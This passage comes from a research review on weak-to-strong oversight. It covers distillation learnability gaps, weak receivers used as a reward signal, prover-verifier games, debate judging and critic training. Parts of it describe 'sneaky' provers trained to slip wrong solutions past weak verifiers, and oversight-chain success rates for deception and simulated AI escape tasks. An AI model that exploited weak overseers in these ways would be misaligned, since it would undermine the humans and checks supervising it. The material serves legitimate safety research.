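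Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same set of 7,500 maths problems. One comparison was between long, reflective reasoning and short reasoning, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. The other was between a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table shows the difference in average score on five maths tests for the Qwen2.5 students:

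| Student | Long minus short reasoning | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The small students did better with short reasoning and the large ones with long reasoning. Four Llama students followed the same pattern, and the change came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the *small model learnability gap*. The reversal for the large and small teachers is weaker. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the average by 0.7 points, and differences such as −0.8 and +0.3 mean little.

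*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added a comparison with untrained students, which the original experiment lacked. In most cases, training on either teacher's solutions had made the student worse, so much of the original experiment compared two harmful options. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the extra examples a stronger teacher can provide.

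Kajitsuka and colleagues ran a new experiment on 15 reasoning tasks where students had more to learn, with every student smaller than its teachers. When the teachers differed in size, training helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed signs of the learnability gap. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, only 2 of 10 did. Most of these results came from single runs on small test sets, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with different random seeds, the gap did not reliably appear. Where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did better or about equally well, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions, not because its reasoning was easier to learn from.

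A larger study by Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students and averaged each result over three runs. The teachers' own scores correlated at 0.66 with the results of the largest student, Qwen3 14B, but at only 0.24 with those of the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Without one poor teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the correlations fall to 0.44 and −0.22. Some pairs of teachers also switched order between students. For example, the 14B student did better with DeepSeek-R1's solutions than with those of the much smaller Qwen3 8B (77.1% vs. 74.6%), while the 3B student did worse (29.6% vs. 34.2%).

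Reinforcement Learning Teachers, a method from the company Sakana AI, shows that solving problems and explaining them can be separate abilities. A teacher with 7 billion parameters receives each problem with its solution, and its training rewards useful explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that students, even one with 32 billion parameters, learned more from these explanations than from the reasoning of far larger teachers. The small teacher could not reliably solve the problems on its own.

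A producer can also omit steps without any gap in capability. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers of the same size with nearly identical scores, 58.98% and 58.92%. Training had pushed the second towards shorter answers, and its student reached 56.88%, compared with 58.96% for the first teacher's student. Terse reasoning seems to have caused the lower result, and a producer's benchmark score would not have revealed this problem.

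Measures that involve the student directly have done better. Yang and colleagues propose the *rank-surprisal ratio*, which they calculate by running the student over a teacher's text:

ratio = sum of token ranks / sum of token surprisals

A token's rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. A low ratio of rank to surprisal means the student would not usually write the text, but the text's tokens are still among the student's likely options. Across the 11 teachers, lower ratios went with better student results, and the rank correlation averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

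*Beyond Imitation* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It gives a student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish the problem. The result can vary with both the student and the solution, even when every solution is correct. Neither measure uses the teacher's score, but both require running the student that will receive the text.

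## What do reversals mean for oversight by weaker models?

In *weak-to-strong oversight*, a weaker model or a person supplies the signal used to evaluate or train a stronger model. Researchers study it because people may have to supervise models whose work they can't fully check. One such signal is how much a text helps a weak receiver. If the texts' usefulness ranking is different for strong receivers, training on that signal may reward the wrong texts.

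A reversal makes a weak model's ranking misleading only when that model, chosen because it is cheaper to run or easier to trust, stands in for a stronger user. If the aim is a solution that a weak checker can follow, the weak checker's ranking is the right one.

### Rewarding outputs that help a weak model

The simplest design uses the usefulness gain as the reward. In *WST* (2025), a teacher model writes instructions for a student model and is rewarded by the student's gain, measured over several attempts with the instructions and ten without. This requires no assumptions about other models if the instructions are for that student, but using it to train a teacher for a stronger model requires assuming that the instructions have the same order of usefulness for both.

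Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide the broadest evidence for that assumption in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each one off at many points and had a weaker model finish the problem. The *transfer utility* of the model that wrote the reasoning is the weaker model's average accuracy across all cut-off points.

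The main receivers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. Roytburg and colleagues also tested stronger receivers on a subset of the problems. Without help, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53 points above the weak receivers' average on the maths problems, yet the ranking of the 12 producers with it as the receiver had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking for Phi-3-Mini. Across seven such comparisons, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

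These rankings compare producers by their average over many problems, whereas a training reward has to compare individual texts. Roytburg and colleagues also used only reasoning that reached the right answer, so they did not test how receivers respond to misleading arguments. Longer reasoning tended to help more, and openings cut off late often contain the answer. But the ranking changed little when the researchers dropped the openings that contained the answer (average correlation of 0.84).

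Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this kind of signal in *Beyond Correctness*. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote its reasoning, which was cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and a 3-billion-parameter model tried to finish it. The larger model earned a reward of 1 if the smaller one succeeded and 0.1 if its own answer was right, plus a reward for correct formatting.

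Rewarding the larger model for reasoning that a weaker model could use raised its accuracy from 89.4% to 92.0% on school maths and from 11.6% to 14.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with training on its own answers alone. So the reward did not make the reasoning worse for the stronger model that wrote it. The experiment doesn't show whether a strong model would benefit from these texts if another model had written them.

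### Solutions that a weak verifier can check

In a *prover-verifier game*, a large model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a small model (the verifier) can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to school maths problems. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, the verifier trains on the new solutions and becomes harder to fool.

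Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions to be legible to people, so it doesn't matter how a strong model would rank them. But their design assumes that a small model and a hurried person find the same solutions easy to check. They tested this assumption with human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

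Results were worse when the gap between prover and verifier was very large or absent. Training worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions had poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed either problem.

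The legible prover was also less accurate, reaching about 60% compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. A user who can check any solution would do better with the more accurate prover, but other users may prefer the legible one.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by training a solver only for correctness and using a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. They give sample outputs but did not measure legibility.

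Even when the solver is wrong, their reward still favours versions of its solution that are at least somewhat convincing. The translator writes four versions, and any version the verifier finds less convincing than average loses 2 points. A version it finds more convincing than average can lose at most about 1.7, because of how the scores are normalised.

A weak model can't always check the reasoning that helps it. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In maths, when Phi-3-Mini flagged reasoning as wrong, it tended to be right more often if the producer had a higher transfer utility (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 in two tests). In graduate-level science, Phi-3-Mini did little better than chance. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had the highest transfer utility of all the producers there, but neither Phi-3-Mini nor the larger OLMo 3 7B caught any of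 its naturally occurring errors.

### Weak judges of debates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, usually a weaker model, picks the winner. The design assumes that a weak judge would pick the same winner as a strong one. If one answer is right and the other wrong, a reversal between two judges means one of them is mistaken.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on the capability of each side, with debates modelled on a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

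P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers.

In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth set, capability made little difference for judges or debaters. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter more than how much more capable the debaters are.

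The pattern was less favourable when the opponent had to hide a flaw in a program and the overseer had to find it. Stronger opponents won more often, but only because more of their flaws worked. The working flaws were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Across a gap of 400 points in general rating, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of deception), 10.0% in the hidden-flaw task, and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI.

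These figures are extrapolations from models from early 2025 and earlier. They are also win rates, so two judges with the same rating could still disagree about many individual debates.

### Critics trained on a weak model's revisions

A critic comments on a solution so that its author can revise it. One way to train a critic is to reward correct verdicts, but a correct verdict may not help the author. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) trained a critic on critiques that had reached the right verdict. On solutions by Qwen2.5 14B to competition maths problems, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when Qwen criticised itself. Yet Qwen solved only 15.0% of the problems after revising with the new critic's comments, compared with 14.5% with its own and 14.4% with no revision.

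Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the result to 18.5%, and further training that also rewarded successful revisions raised it to 21.2%. The extra training time may explain part of the second increase. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also rewards critics for the revisions they lead to. Its trained 7-billion-parameter critics outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training.

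If the reward comes from a weak author's revisions, the design assumes that the same comments would also help a strong author. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this most directly. They trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and rewarded it when an unmodified copy of the same model revised its program and passed all the tests. They then gave the critic's comments to the stronger GPT-4o. These are the percentages of problems solved after one revision, averaged over five runs:

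| Critic | Qwen, CodeContests | GPT-4o, CodeContests | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.4 | 20.2 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Trained Qwen | 11.8 | 23.0 | 33.2 | 33.4 |

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the three critics ranked in the same order whether Qwen or GPT-4o wrote the solutions. The trained critic raised Qwen's score by 3.9 points and GPT-4o's by 2.4. After five rounds of criticism and revision, the gains were 8.4 and 4.8 points.

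The percentages imply 825 attempts each by Qwen and GPT-4o, so we can estimate the trained critic's effect on failures and successes separately. It fixed about 5% of Qwen's failures and 6% of GPT-4o's, and broke about 11% of Qwen's correct programs and 12% of GPT-4o's. It was therefore about as good a critic for GPT-4o, the stronger model, as for Qwen, but the gain was smaller because GPT-4o had more correct programs to break.

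On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the ranking of the three critics completely reversed between Qwen and GPT-4o. The trained critic was the best for Qwen and the worst for GPT-4o. But the two models' unaided scores differed by less than two points, so a capability gap probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The differences were also small. The trained critic beat the untrained one by 6 attempts out of about 560 for Qwen and lost by 11 for GPT-4o. Under the unpaired formula, these differences are 0.4 and 0.7 standard errors, below the 1.645 in each direction that Gail and Simon's test requires. On the third benchmark, MBPP+, the two authors were again about equal, and no critic changed either author's score by more than about a point.

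Only CodeContests tests whether the reward carries over to a stronger author, and it did carry over there. But both authors still failed most of those problems, so it is unclear what would happen with an author that solves nearly all of them.

Xie and colleagues also compared untrained critics of different sizes, but their results do not support their conclusion that critics weaker than the model they critique usually do harm. Of the three pairings with a weaker critic, one lost 9%, one stayed the same and one gained 30%. These percentages are relative to starting scores that may have been only about ten solved problems, in which case one problem would change the score by roughly 10%.

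### Training a strong model on weak labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a test in which the weak model is the producer and the strong model the receiver. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, a small model first trains on correct labels and then labels new examples. A large model, the student, trains on those imperfect labels. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

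PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level student could recover a substantial part of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

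A student can beat its labeller because it does not copy every mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this also affects which labeller is best. For certain simple linear students, they prove that

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the labeller's error that the student can reproduce

The formula implies that two students can rank the same labellers in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with two students that would both make no errors if the labels were perfect:

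| Average squared error | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Part that both students can reproduce | 1 | 4 |
| Part that only the stronger student can reproduce | 9 | 1 |
| **Weaker student's error** | 1 | 4 |
| **Stronger student's error** | 10 | 5 |

The weaker student does better with labeller A because it can't reproduce most of A's mistakes. The stronger student can learn all of them, so it does better with B. Anyone who picked a labeller by training the weaker student first would pick the wrong one for the stronger student.

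Choosing the more accurate labeller can also fail. In this example that would be B, which is the wrong choice for the weaker student. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine the best choice, however much there is. In one of their constructions, each labeller gives the same labels in two different situations, but the best mixture gives the first labeller a weight of 5/8 in one and 3/8 in the other. Some correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed depends on how many labellers there are to choose from, not on the student's size.

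Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so these formulas don't apply to it exactly. But large models can also learn too much from weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its labeller, even when the student was much larger.

Burns and colleagues tried to limit such copying by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) retrained students on the examples they were most confident about, which helped in some settings.

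### What a weak receiver's reward selects for

A reward from a weak receiver can favour spelled-out steps, the answer itself, or errors that the receiver can't detect.

Spelled-out steps may also help a strong receiver, as Lan and colleagues' edited spreadsheet files helped gpt-5.4. But they can also hinder it, as a small model's many checks hindered Gemini in *WikiSkill*. Extra steps seem most likely to help a strong receiver that performs them inconsistently, and to harm one that has a better method or a tight limit on its work.

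Giving a model the answer helps if it would otherwise get that problem wrong, but helps little on the next problem. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* discourages the teacher from simply giving away the answer by adding a second term to the reward. This term measures how plausible each word of the explanation would be to a student that, unlike the teacher, has only the question. It lowers the reward if the explanation jumps to something the student would have had no reason to write.

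Undetected errors don't help a strong receiver, and they can mislead it if it trusts the text. They are dangerous mainly when the reward depends on the weak model's approval. If the reward depends on whether the weak model solves the problem, an argument that leads it to a wrong answer gets no reward.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the danger by training provers only to convince the verifier. They counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Verifiers ten times larger resisted the attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested.

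As the game went on, the sneaky prover's mistakes became confined to smaller parts of its solutions. GPT-4 still rated the worst part of each solution very low, so a stronger model could find the flaw if it checked for one.

### Are weak receivers good stand-ins?

The best argument for using weak receivers is statistical. They have more room to improve, and their scores can spread further apart, as they did across Bao and colleagues' skill libraries. Roytburg and colleagues also found a wider spread between producers with Phi-3-Mini than with any stronger receiver, though often only slightly. Small models are also cheap enough to run millions of times. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 6.4 million completions from models that each fit on a single graphics processor.

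Suppose text A is 3 points better than text B for a strong receiver. As calculated earlier, a test on 200 tasks per text would wrongly favour B 27% of the time. Now suppose the two texts differ by 10 points for a weak receiver, whose true ranking disagrees with the strong receiver's in one case out of six. The same test on the weak receiver would pick the wrong text for the strong receiver about 18% of the time, so the weak receiver is the better guide here. The strong receiver becomes the better guide at about 500 tasks per text, because more testing reduces noise but can't remove the disagreement between the two true rankings.

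The best argument against weak receivers is that training a producer on their reward favours texts they overrate, so their disagreements with stronger receivers should become more common as training continues. The one-in-six figure applies to texts that nobody has optimised for the weak receiver. Roytburg and colleagues' high correlations come from 12 producers that nobody had trained to help Phi-3-Mini, so they offer little reassurance. Xie and colleagues' critic is better evidence, because it was trained on a weaker author's results and still helped a stronger one on CodeContests.

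Weak receivers therefore look safer for screening a fixed set of texts than for supplying a training reward.

### Checking the signal during training

A developer can periodically test a strong receiver on a sample of the producer's outputs, using tasks with known answers. If the weak receiver's gain keeps rising while the strong receiver's falls, the producer has started to exploit the weak one. The strong receiver's results must stay out of the reward, or the producer may learn to exploit that receiver too. When no stronger model is available, a fresh copy of the producer can serve as the strong receiver.

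One strong receiver may not be enough, because harm can be greatest for receivers of intermediate capability, as it was with Hu and Ramachandran's outdated notes. Using several receivers of different capability would reveal this. They should also come from more than one model family. When Roytburg and colleagues used a larger Qwen model as the receiver, producers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places in the maths ranking.

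A developer can test what the reward is reinforcing by replacing the content of the output and seeing whether the gain remains. The developer can compare an explanation with the bare answer and with an equally long explanation of a different problem. If the bare answer produces the same gain, the receiver didn't need the explanation, and if the unrelated explanation does, the content made no difference. For criticism, the developer can compare it with a bare instruction to try again, since some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.
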